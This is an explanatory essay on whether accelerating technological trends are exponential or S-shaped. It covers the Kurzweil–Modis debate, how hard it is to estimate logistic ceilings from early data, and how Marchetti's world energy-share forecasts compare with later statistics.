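# S-curve readings of accelerating technological change

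## Accelerating change and the S-curve reply

Many measures of technology have grown faster and faster over the past century, including the computing speed that a thousand dollars buys. In lists of the great events of natural and human history, the events also get closer together towards the present. Some writers extend such trends to a "singularity", a time when change becomes too fast for people to follow. Others reply that the trends are the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply for a while and then levels off.

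Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is the best-known advocate of the first view. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029, and people to merge with it and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, has argued against him for two decades. Modis thinks the curve is about to bend or has already begun to.

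Kurzweil and Modis work partly from the same data. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, reproduces 28 turning points that Modis had distilled from other scholars' lists of major events since the big bang, and sees continual acceleration in them. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had already fitted an S-curve to such points and concluded that change reached its top speed around 1990. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, put the peak in the early twenty-first century, with more hedging. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* contrasts the evidence for Kurzweil's forecast, a century of computing, with the evidence for Modis's, events since the big bang. But Kurzweil also uses the long record, so the choice of data cannot fully explain their disagreement, and much depends on which curve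 each man fits to the points.

### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. A quantity of 100 that grows by 10% a year reaches 110 after one year, 121 after two and about 259 after ten. Each year's increase is larger than the last. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward represent multiplication by the same factor, the path is a straight line.

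Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate rises over time. If 100 grows by 2% in the first year, 3% in the second and 4% in the third, it reaches 102, then 105.1, then 109.3, and its line on a logarithmic scale bends upward. A quantity that grows this way can still be finite at every future date.

Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity of 100 takes 40 years to double, and the doubling time then halves with each doubling, to 20 years, then 10, then 5. The doubling times never add up to more than 80 years, so the quantity passes every finite number before year 80. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. It occurs only if the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, describes scientific discovery as doubling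 about every 15 years with a diminishing doubling period, and therefore calls the process super-exponential and only possibly hyperbolic.

Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in this strict sense. He says growth rates will remain finite, though so extreme that they will look like a rupture to people who have not merged with their machines. When Modis fits an exponential to historical turning points, his horizontal axis counts the turning points, not the years. If each gap in time is a fixed fraction of the gap before it, the growth is exponential per event but hyperbolic by the calendar, so his exponential fit runs to infinity at a definite date.

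### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that the acceleration will continue because an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. As the process becomes more productive, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. Doubling every ten years would make the rate 1,024 times as high after a century. This is roughly how he arrives at his often-repeated figure of twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of its first year.

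His main quantitative evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century, ranked by speed per thousand dollars. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil also offers a small model of why this should happen. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The power of computers is proportional to W, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to that power, so

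dW/dt = cW,

where c is a constant. The solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, and the growth rate of W rises exponentially in its turn. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

Neither equation has a term for a limit. Kurzweil illustrates the standard objection with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. He concedes that any single technical method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve. But he argues that inventors find another method when one nears exhaustion, and computing had already passed from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He considers the resources behind the whole sequence relatively unbounded, because they are the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety that human ingenuity and changing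 markets supply. He expects the physical limits on how much computation matter and energy can support to become important within a couple of centuries, but not this century.

The argument depends heavily on those handovers. Kurzweil counts at least four in computing. They are some evidence that another will come, but they don't establish that it will come promptly or bring as large a gain.

### The logistic equation

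Modis's reply starts from the rabbits. In a fenced field they multiply freely while grass is plentiful and more slowly as it gets scarce. The simplest equation for this is the logistic equation:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M).

X is the size of the growing quantity, M is the ceiling it approaches, and a is its growth rate when X is tiny. Without the bracket, the equation describes exponential growth, as in the simpler of Kurzweil's two models. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, which starts close to 1 and shrinks toward 0 as X approaches M. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes the rate of growth as proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth remaining.

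The solution is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

Here t₀ is the midpoint, or inflection point, the time when X reaches half its ceiling. Penetration is the current level of X as a percentage of the ceiling. The ceiling, steepness and midpoint together determine the whole curve.

Modis draws an example S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and an initial growth rate of 0.1, or 10% a year. The table shows its behaviour at several stages, calculated from the equation. The last column gives the forecasting error from extending the early exponential.

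| Penetration | Growth rate per year | Units added per year | Exponential too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 1.9 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 900% |

On an S-curve, "slowing down" can mean a fall in the percentage growth rate, which happens from the start, or a fall in the number of units added per year, which begins only at the midpoint. Plotted against time, the units added per year form a symmetrical bell, which Modis calls the life cycle. When he says that the pace of change is peaking, he means that history is near the top of such a bell. After the peak, change would continue, but there would be less of it in each period.

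The logistic equation clearly makes sense for growth that spreads through a fixed population. A rumour spreads when someone who has heard it meets someone who hasn't. Epidemics spread in much the same way, and so, roughly, do sales of a new product. The ceiling, M, is then a number of people, which a forecaster can at least try to count. For a quantity such as computing speed, there is no population to count, so M has to come from physics or from the shape of the data.

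Modis accepts that a new S-curve can start where an old one ends. He disagrees with Kurzweil about the envelope curve, the larger curve that a series of S-curves traces. Kurzweil takes the envelope to be at least exponential, while Modis argues that it is itself logistic and will also saturate, and that slow periods separate the successive S-curves.

### The logistic analysts

Modis inherited the method from work on competing technologies. In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971), two researchers at General Electric, proposed that when a new technology displaces an old one, its market share rises along a logistic curve. They reported remarkably good fits for a wide variety of substitutions. Using market share gives forecasters a great advantage because they know the ceiling, 100%, before they fit the curve.

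Cesare Marchetti (1927–2023), an Italian physicist, applied the model to larger subjects. He had spent most of his early career on nuclear power. According to the Aspen Global Change Institute's profile *Cesare Marchetti*, he researched heavy water production and directed a large materials division at Euratom, the European atomic energy body. In 1974 he joined the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. There he worked with Nebojsa Nakicenovic, a young research assistant who gathered historical data on energy, steel and the replacement of horses by motor vehicles. They extended Fisher and Pry's model from two competitors to several, using the world's energy sources as their main example.

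Marchetti saw "growth to limits" in almost everything, including the output of composers, though he did not preach scarcity. In a 1979 paper he calculated that the Earth could support a trillion people. He often had to supply the limit himself. In IIASA's *In Memory of Cesare Marchetti 1927-2023* (2023), his colleague Arnulf Grubler recalls that Marchetti plotted the data by hand and chose the ceiling by looking at the series. Grubler says the ceiling of an unfinished process is considerably uncertain, but that Marchetti's estimates by eye proved quite accurate when tested, and were better than those of formal algorithms where data were too few. This account comes from a memorial tribute and includes no figures, so it is weak evidence that the method was accurate, but it describes well how much the method relied on judgement.

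Modis, born in Greece in 1943, earned a doctorate in particle physics at Columbia University and did research at Brookhaven and CERN. He then spent more than a decade at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, where he led a group of management consultants, and later founded a forecasting firm, Growth Dynamics. He has applied logistic curves to product sales, diseases, populations and stock prices. He writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he noticed in the mid-1990s that historical turning points were crowding together, and thought he was the first to notice until he found a growing movement around the idea. He stayed away from the movement because it seemed unscientific to him.

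### Three separate claims

The reply to Kurzweil contains three claims, and they need different evidence:

- Every real growth process has some limit.
- Observers can estimate the limit from the data so far.
- The limit is near.

Hardly anyone disputes that exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. According to Modis, Kurzweil admits that his exponentials will turn into S-curves but answers that this will happen too late to matter. A limit doesn't imply a logistic curve, though, because growth can also overshoot and collapse, or slow down far more gradually than it sped up.

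The second claim is harder to support because the early part of a logistic curve with a low ceiling is almost identical to that of a curve with a much higher ceiling and a later midpoint. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis criticizes Kurzweil and his followers for not estimating uncertainties, and a fitted ceiling needs an uncertainty estimate too.

The third claim goes further, since a ceiling may exist, and may even be known, and still be a thousand times higher than the present level. Modis makes all three claims within a few paragraphs of *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011). He assumes that any real exponential is part of some logistic curve, and argues that a process reaches Kurzweil's "knee", the stage at which growth starts to look explosive, at between about 10% and 13% of its final level. The knee cannot come much later than 13%, because by then the exponential and the S-curve already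 differ by 15% and an observer would notice. It cannot come before 10%, because a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its final growth can't have a serious impact on society. Any trend now at its knee can therefore grow by a factor of only 7 to 10, and Modis can think of no trend for which that would be alarming.

The upper bound is reasonable, because if good data still show no bend, penetration is probably low. But low penetration implies a high ceiling, and only the lower bound limits how high that ceiling could be. The lower bound rests on the seedling and an appeal to common sense. It assumes that anything that already matters a great deal has reached at least a tenth of its final size, which is the third claim used as a premise. The 10% figure also doesn't hold in all of Modis's own examples. Modis places one knee at 7% penetration, which leaves room for a fourteenfold rise.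 Whether a further tenfold or fourteenfold rise would be harmless also depends on what is rising.

Kurzweil's claim that computing will not reach its limits this century is also a claim about the size of M, so it needs the same kind of support. Smooth past growth cannot establish it, because a logistic curve looks just as smooth at 1% penetration.

Comparing old forecasts with later data is one way to test the second and third claims. Some forecasts concern quantities with a natural limit, such as shares of the energy market, and others concern quantities with no evident limit, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can do. Forecasters can err by extending growth past a real ceiling, as did those who expected AIDS deaths to multiply without end. They can also err by fitting a premature ceiling, a limit that the quantity later passes.

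## How much early data can say about a ceiling

Whether observers can estimate a limit from the data so far depends on how they fit the curve. The procedure is simple enough to do by hand, and a few small examples show where it works and where it fails.

### Fitting the curve

The logistic curve, X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), turns into a straight line on a different scale. Divide the growth already achieved, X, by the growth remaining, M − X, and take the natural logarithm:

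log(X/(M − X)) = a(t − t₀).

This line has slope a and crosses zero at the midpoint, t₀. The forecaster doesn't know M, so he or she guesses a value, plots log(X/(M − X)) against time and checks whether the points fall on a line. The forecaster then tries other values and keeps the one that gives the straightest line.

Suppose a quantity measures 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 at equal intervals. For the line to be straight, X/(M − X) must grow by the same factor at every step. These are the factors for three trial ceilings:

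| Trial ceiling | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The line bends upward if the trial ceiling is too low and downward if it is too high. The correct ceiling, 100, is easy to find here because the data run up to 90.

Modis uses a computer to fit M, a and t₀ together. The program divides each gap between data and curve by the likely error of that data point, squares the results and adds them up. The best curve is the one with the smallest total, called chi-square. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) considers this the best technique but admits that the likely errors are usually rough guesses. They have to cover real departures from the trend as well as counting mistakes. The list of Nobel prizes, for example, contains no counting errors, but the wartime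 years without prizes are still a large fluctuation. Official figures also change. When Modis updated his curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, some of the old numbers had moved by up to 80%.

### Why the ceiling hardly shows at first

Let E be the exponential that the logistic curve follows at the start. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula is negligible, so E = Me^(a(t − t₀)). It follows that e^(−a(t − t₀)) = M/E, and the formula becomes X = M/(1 + M/E), or

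X = E/(1 + E/M).

The ceiling affects X only through the fraction E/M, which is tiny at first. When E is 11.1, X is 9.1 with a ceiling of 50, 10.0 with a ceiling of 100, 11.0 with a ceiling of 1,000, and 11.1 with no ceiling. A measurement that is off by a few per cent cannot distinguish the last two cases, although X can still grow by a factor of about 90 in the first of them and without limit in the second.

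The same equation gives the ceiling a forecaster would infer from a faulty measurement. If the true ceiling is 100 and the true value of X is 10.0, a reading 5% too low implies a ceiling of 66, and a reading 5% too high implies 194. With errors of 10%, the implied ceilings are 48 and 1,221. Any reading above 11.1 implies no ceiling.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the early growth rate from the same few points used to look for a ceiling, which makes the ceiling harder to detect. For example, a quantity heading for a ceiling of 100 might measure 0.41, 1.22, 3.57 and 10.0 at equal intervals. By the fourth point, its initial exponential is 11% too high. But a slightly slower exponential passes within 2% of all four points, so the data would have to be accurate to better than 2% to reveal any bend.

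Modis sets the upper limit for the "knee" at 13% penetration because the gap between an S-curve and its early exponential has reached 15% by then. If p is the penetration as a fraction, the gap is p/(1 − p) of the curve's current value, and 0.13/0.87 is about 15%. In his 2012 chapter, however, he describes the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling. Measured that way, it would be p²/(1 − p), or about 2%, which is hard to see on a chart that extends to the ceiling.

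Modis's own oil data suggest that 13% is too early. An exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does, and by 1951 the logistic had reached around 20% of its ceiling. Modis explains in a footnote that this fitted exponential differs slightly from the one the S-curve started from, but a forecaster in 1951 could have drawn only the fitted one.

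### Debecker and Modis's simulations

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis generated artificial data along known S-curves, added random errors, and fitted some 35,000 curves to see how well the fits recovered the originals. By their rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. Modis's 2007 article puts the confidence for the same 20% margin at 95% rather than 90%, so the rule is approximate.

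The full study consists of look-up tables, which Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, used to attach errors to three fitted ceilings:

| Series | Penetration | Error on the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from standard wells | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because their confidence levels and data quality differ, but the error clearly shrinks as the data cover more of the curve.

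Debecker and Modis drew their artificial data from logistic curves, so their tables apply only if the real process is logistic too. To use the tables, a forecaster also needs to know the penetration, which is calculated from the fitted ceiling. Suppose production stands at 30 and the fit gives a ceiling of 100. The forecaster looks up 30% penetration and reports a ceiling between 70 and 130. If the true ceiling is 1,000, the data covered only 3% of the curve, and the forecaster used the wrong line of the table.

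Modis also warns that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling, because the curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make the bias worse. His remedy is to run several fits with different weights on the data points and keep the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He correctly replied to critics that this was within the expected error, but the look-up tables describe a single fit to random data and don't cover the judgement involved in choosing among several.

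In the simulations described in excerpts from Modis's 1992 book *Prediction*, collected in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), fits with slower growth tended to have higher ceilings. Modis likens this to a candle that burns at both ends and has a short life. It seems more likely that the pattern arises because a steep start with a low ceiling and a gentler start with a high ceiling can pass through the same points, so an error in one estimate brings an error in the other. Modis also argues that when growth in competition departs from the model, the forecaster should look for a mistake in how he applied it and not doubt the model, but a forecaster who does this will learn little from a ceiling estimate that turns out to be wrong.

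### Other tests of the method

Modis reports that some researchers reject his optimism. In a section he wrote for *Forecasting* (2020), a survey by 80 specialists, he mentions Marinakis and Walsh's view that no ceiling fitted before the curve's midpoint can be trusted.

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) sampled a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 at 16 random times, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no solution with data up to 12% penetration and failed again with data up to the midpoint. Over repeated trials, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 with data up to 88%, and from 0.90 to 1.18 with data up to 95%.

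These results look much worse than Debecker and Modis's, but part of the difference comes from the noise. Cook's errors stay the same size along the whole curve, and at the start they are about seven times as large as the quantity being measured. Debecker and Modis's rule assumes errors of at most 10% of each point. Software can also cause a failure to converge, so one reader of Cook's post tried a different statistical method on 10,000 early points. It estimated the growth rate to within about 10%, but the ceiling and the midpoint remained poorly determined.

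In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain that early data from a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, carry much information about the growth rate and almost none about the damping that eventually stops the growth. They cite work by Daly and colleagues, who found that after around the midpoint, new data determine the estimate of the ceiling and add little about the growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reaches a similar result for population growth. Data from the early and middle stages contain some information about the ceiling, but the range of plausible values is extremely wide.

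One of Sandberg and colleagues' experiments gives only weak evidence that early data can reveal a ceiling. They took five noisy points from before the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. But they had assumed at the outset that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so they could have got the correct ceiling from this assumption alone, without using the data.

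Their simulated epidemics provide stronger evidence. When they refitted a logistic curve each day, the estimated midpoint kept moving with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. They report that fits made before the midpoint generally place it close to the present and put the ceiling at about twice the present level. A forecaster who finds that growth is peaking should therefore check whether the same method, applied ten years earlier, would have found that growth was peaking then.

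Forecasters have underestimated the ceilings of real epidemics from early data. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 and predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. When they wrote in 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. They attribute some of the error to policy failures and to later waves that the model did not include, but they note that forecasts of this kind were consistently too low.

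### Three choices that move the ceiling

Two careful forecasters can draw different ceilings from the same numbers. One reason is that they measure errors differently. Consider a quantity that doubles four times and then falls short:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Logistic, ceiling 51 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8 | 16 | 27 |

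On the raw scale, the exponential misses the last point by 5, and its squared errors add up to 25. The logistic's add up to only 0.5, so it fits much better. On a logarithmic scale, which measures percentage errors, the exponential misses one point by about 19%, while the logistic is 37% too low at the start, and the exponential's squared errors add up to a tenth of the logistic's. The logistic that fits best on the logarithmic scale would have a higher ceiling. The raw scale makes sense if errors stay the same size as the quantity grows, and the logarithmic scale if they grow with it. For a series that has grown a thousandfold, a fit on the raw scale depends almost entirely on the latest points.

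Modis says Kurzweil mistook US economic output for an exponential because a wide straight band on a logarithmic chart hid a gentle bend. Modis's own logistic fit has a chi-square of 1,112, against 3,250 for the exponential. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit worse by the same measure. A curve that fits well should also have a chi-square near the number of data points, if the error estimates are right. There are only about eighty annual figures for the period, so if Modis used those, either his error estimates were far too small or neither curve describes the economy well.

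The estimated ceiling also depends on the time window of the data. In the table above, the first five points lie exactly on an exponential with no ceiling, and the last three lie exactly on a logistic with a ceiling of 51. Modis fitted two logistic steps to daily COVID-19 infections in the United States between March and July 2020, after leaving out three eastern states. He took the plateaus to be the number of infections that Americans were willing to tolerate at the time. Far larger waves followed that winter. Modis says that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that happened during the period of the data. These include a competitor's new product if competitors launched such products before, but not a nuclear war.

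Forecasters also have to choose whether to fit the curve to yearly amounts or to the running total. Modis did both for Microsoft's revenue and got very different forecasts. A running total can level off only if the yearly amount falls towards zero. In 2007 he preferred the running-total fit, and thought Microsoft's cumulative revenue might be halfway to its ceiling. The company's annual revenue has since grown several times over.

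The choice of curve can matter most of all. The logistic is symmetric, with its fastest growth at exactly half the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative, grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then takes longer to level off. Its equation is

dX/dt = cX log(M/X),

where c is a constant. Suppose a quantity grows tenfold, from 1 to 10, while its growth rate falls from 10% a year to 9%. On a logistic curve, every added unit lowers the growth rate by the same amount. Nine units cost one percentage point, so 90 units will cost all ten, and the ceiling is 91. On a Gompertz curve, every tenfold rise lowers the growth rate by the same amount. It takes ten tenfold rises to use up the ten points, and the ceiling is ten billion.

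Analysts can estimate the shape of the curve from the data instead of assuming it. Marinakis (2012), in *Forecasting technology diffusion with the Richards model*, uses a curve with an extra parameter that lets it imitate the logistic, the Gompertz and others, and tests it on the early parts of curves. But the extra parameter also has to be estimated from the same early points. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, used simulated data in 1998 to show that goodness of fit alone is not enough to identify the right model.

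In some cases, even perfect early data can't reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are purely exponential up to half of their ceiling, so no measurement before that point could tell one ceiling from another. Real markets can present a similar problem, because the first buyers of a new technology are usually enthusiasts, and if the majority behave differently, early sales carry no information about them. Sandberg and colleagues also simulate two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts are indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

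### Modis's knee argument

Modis's claim that a trend at its "knee" has already reached about a tenth of its ceiling depends on knowing the ceiling, which early data rarely reveal. He supports the claim with three cases. He places the knee of US oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, and puts production then at 7% of its ceiling. For world population, he chooses the middle of the nineteenth century and gets 8%, using a curve to which he has added a constant base level. For microchips, he starts from Gordon Moore's expectation of three more doublings, which allows growth by a factor of eight at most and puts the level at the time at 12.5%. In his chart of the same data, he requires the curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s.

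Each percentage is the level at the knee divided by a ceiling that Modis had already fitted or assumed. If the true ceilings were ten times as high, the three knees would lie at about 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.25%, and the exercise would give no way to detect the mistake, so the cases illustrate the rule but cannot test it. A test would compare the levels at knees that people identified at the time with the levels at which growth actually stopped. It would also need a fixed way to find the knee, because Modis points out that an exponential has no knee and that the apparent bend moves when someone changes the chart's vertical scale.

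Modis's remaining argument is that, as a matter of common sense, nothing below a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society. COVID-19 is a counterexample. Governments had already closed schools and borders when the world had counted 14 million infections, the total predicted in the July 2020 forecast, and the count later rose at least tenfold. Modis could answer that each wave was a separate S-curve, but then the ceiling of the current curve would be a poor guide to how much more growth is coming, which is what the knee argument is supposed to settle.

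Data that show no bend away from an exponential set a minimum for the ceiling but no maximum. On a logistic curve, X = E/(1 + E/M), where X is the level, E is the early exponential extended forward, and M is the ceiling. If the early growth rate is known and the measurements are accurate to 5%, the absence of a bend implies that E/M is below about 0.05, so the ceiling is at least about twenty times the present level.

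A more reliable estimate of the ceiling has to come from knowing what will stop the growth. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the essay behind *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Armstrong notes that a disease cannot infect more people than exist, so population size limits the ceiling even when nobody can predict the midpoint. Early in the pandemic, two other researchers proposed that logistic forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. The ceilings those two estimated turned out to be far too low, so Sandberg and colleagues would consider trusting the rule only where independent evidence fixes the ceiling. Market shares come closest to meeting that condition because they always add up to 100%.

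## World energy: technologies competing for shares

Marchetti began with market shares. In the 1970s he forecast the shares of the world's energy sources, and his forecast became the best-known chart in the field. It can now be checked against almost fifty years of later statistics.

### One technology replaces another

Let F be the new technology's share of the market and 1 − F the old one's. In Fisher and Pry's model,

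log(F/(1 − F)) = at + b,

where t is time, a is the speed of the takeover and b fixes its date. This is the usual straight line for fitting a logistic curve, with the ceiling already set at 1, or 100% of the market. Only a and b are unknown, so two data points are enough to draw the line, and any further points serve to reduce the effect of noise.

Suppose a new process makes 10% of a country's steel in 1980 and 20% in 1985. The ratio of new to old steel rises from 1/9 to 1/4, which is a factor of 2.25. According to the model, it keeps rising by that factor every five years:

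| | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New/old | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.27 | 2.85 | 6.41 |
| New share | 10% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% | 86% |

Here a is log(2.25)/5, or about 0.16 a year, and the new process reaches half the market in mid-1993. If the 1985 figure had been 19% instead of 20%, the midpoint would come about a year later. When the ceiling was unknown, an error of the same relative size lowered the estimated ceiling from 100 to 66.

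Fisher and Pry assumed that a new technology that has captured a few per cent of the market will go on to take all of it. They also warned, as Modis notes, that part of a market may be "locked" to the old technology. A third technology can also arrive before the second has finished taking over. The shares together cannot exceed 100%, but no single technology has to come near that limit.

### Several competitors

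The world has usually had more than two important energy sources at once. Marchetti (1977), in *Primary energy substitution models*, first applied the substitution idea to them, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, set out the full method. It has three rules:

- A new source gains share along a logistic curve.
- A declining source loses share along a logistic curve, whatever the newcomers do.
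- The oldest source that is still gaining share takes whatever the others leave.

Without the last rule, the separate curves would not add up to 100%. Suppose coal has half of the market and its ratio F/(1 − F) halves every decade, while the same ratio for gas doubles. Oil takes the remainder:

| | Start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
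| Gas | 6% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Oil | 44% | 56% | 60% | 56% | 44% |

Oil's share peaks at 60%. The calculation derives this peak entirely from how fast coal's share falls and gas's share rises, without any information about oil, so an error about gas also makes the oil figure wrong.

After the peak, oil has to switch to a logistic decline. The computer program calculates y = log(F/(1 − F)) for oil and makes the switch when the ratio of y's curvature to its slope, y″/y′, reaches a minimum. From then on, oil declines along a straight line on the logistic scale, and gas takes the remainder. Marchetti and Nakicenovic derived this switching rule from the pattern of past substitutions, not from a theory of why energy users change fuels.

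### Tests and warnings

Marchetti and Nakicenovic used 60 databases to examine about 300 cases, covering the world, individual countries and smaller systems such as electricity generation. They found a consistently good fit and chose the examples they printed mainly for teaching. But a good fit to past data is weaker evidence than a good forecast, and they had worked out their rules from a few of the same cases.

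In one test that came closer to a forecast, Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted the curves to world data from 1900 to 1920 only, then extended them for fifty years. Despite a depression and a world war, the curves stayed close to the real shares. The curve for gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920, was off by about 7 percentage points at the end. The result is impressive, though they already knew the later history when they designed the method. A forecaster in 1920 also could not have known that no new source would matter before 1970.

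The steadiness of the curves led them to conclude that it was "as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock". A new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, so its ratio F/(1 − F) doubled about every 15 years. Wars and crises pushed the shares off course only briefly.

They warned of several problems with using the charts for prediction. A new source often grows fast at first on outside money, then slows down at 2% or 3% of the market, when it has to cover its own costs, so a line fitted to its early growth will be too steep. The model also cannot predict the arrival of a new source. They considered nuclear power the weakest point of their forecast, because it had only just passed 1% of the market and its slope was still unknown. They called their projections exploratory and said that their main task was to find order in the past.

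### The forecast and the outcome

The forecast was nevertheless that coal would fade relatively quickly, oil would decline, and natural gas would dominate world energy for about fifty years. Nuclear power would supply 6% of the world's energy in 2000, or 10% in a faster scenario. "Solfus", Marchetti's name for a future source that might be solar power or nuclear fusion, would come next. Its curve was hypothetical, starting in 2000 with the same slope as nuclear power.

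In *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*, Marchetti (1984) called natural gas "the fuel of our lifetime", ruled out a return of coal and gave "soft" energies essentially no chance for fifty years. He assumed that nuclear power would have a 10% share in 2000, and that Solfus would have 1% in 2000 and 10% in 2030.

In *Energy scenarios*, Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008) compared Marchetti's projected shares for coal, oil and gas at the end of the century with the actual shares. The table adds shares for 2025, calculated from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

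| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 28% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 6% or 10% | at most 7% | 5% |
| Solfus (solar) | 1% | well below 1% | 2% |

The figure for nuclear power around 2000 is an upper limit. Coal, oil and gas left about 13% for everything else, and hydropower took about 6% of the total.

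Gas was the largest miss. Marchetti extended its growth to more than half of the market, but it stopped at about a quarter and is still in third place. The error for coal went the other way. Marchetti had argued that coal could not recover because none of the substitutions he had analysed showed a revival. But coal contributed more than any other source to the growth of world energy supply between 1996 and 2005, as China industrialized. Coal use reached a record 166 exajoules in 2025, according to Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and the world used about 600 of them that year.)

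The cautious scenario for nuclear power was about right for 2000. But a logistic curve that passes through 1% in 1970 and 6% in 2000 reaches about 23% in 2025, more than four times the actual share. Evans and Nam attribute the end of nuclear power's rise to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had marked the nuclear part of their forecast as doubtful. They were far more confident in the curves for coal and gas, which rested on many decades of data but were already badly wrong by 2000.

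National forecasts were no more accurate where the shares seemed to be changing fastest. Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected from their curves that oil would virtually disappear as a primary energy source in West Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Belgium by 2000. They found this strange and wondered what cars would run on. Oil was still Europe's largest energy source in 2025, with 40% of the total.

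Solar power grew more slowly than in the Solfus scenario, which implies a share of about 7% in 2025. Its actual share was about 2% counting the electricity produced, or 4% counting the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce it. Marchetti's forecast of fifty years without "soft" energies ran until 2034, but wind and solar power already generated 17% of the world's electricity in 2025. Together they also added more to the world's energy supply that year than any other source.

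Other forecasters of the time did worse with new sources. The energy historian Vaclav Smil collected some of their predictions in *Energy at the Crossroads* (Smil, 2006). In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the country would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it got less than 7% of that. Amory Lovins, an advocate of small-scale renewable energy, expected renewables to supply about 30% of American energy by 2000, ten times their actual share. Marchetti and Nakicenovic avoided errors of this size because they assumed that any new source would need decades to become important.

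Wood declines smoothly towards nothing on their chart, but they had no figures for it after 1950 and assumed that little was still in use. According to Smil, the world's use of wood, charcoal and crop residues roughly doubled during the twentieth century, and these fuels still supplied about 10% of its energy in the early 2000s. The switch from wood to coal therefore looked complete partly because of missing data. The 2025 shares also omit most of this energy, because the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels.

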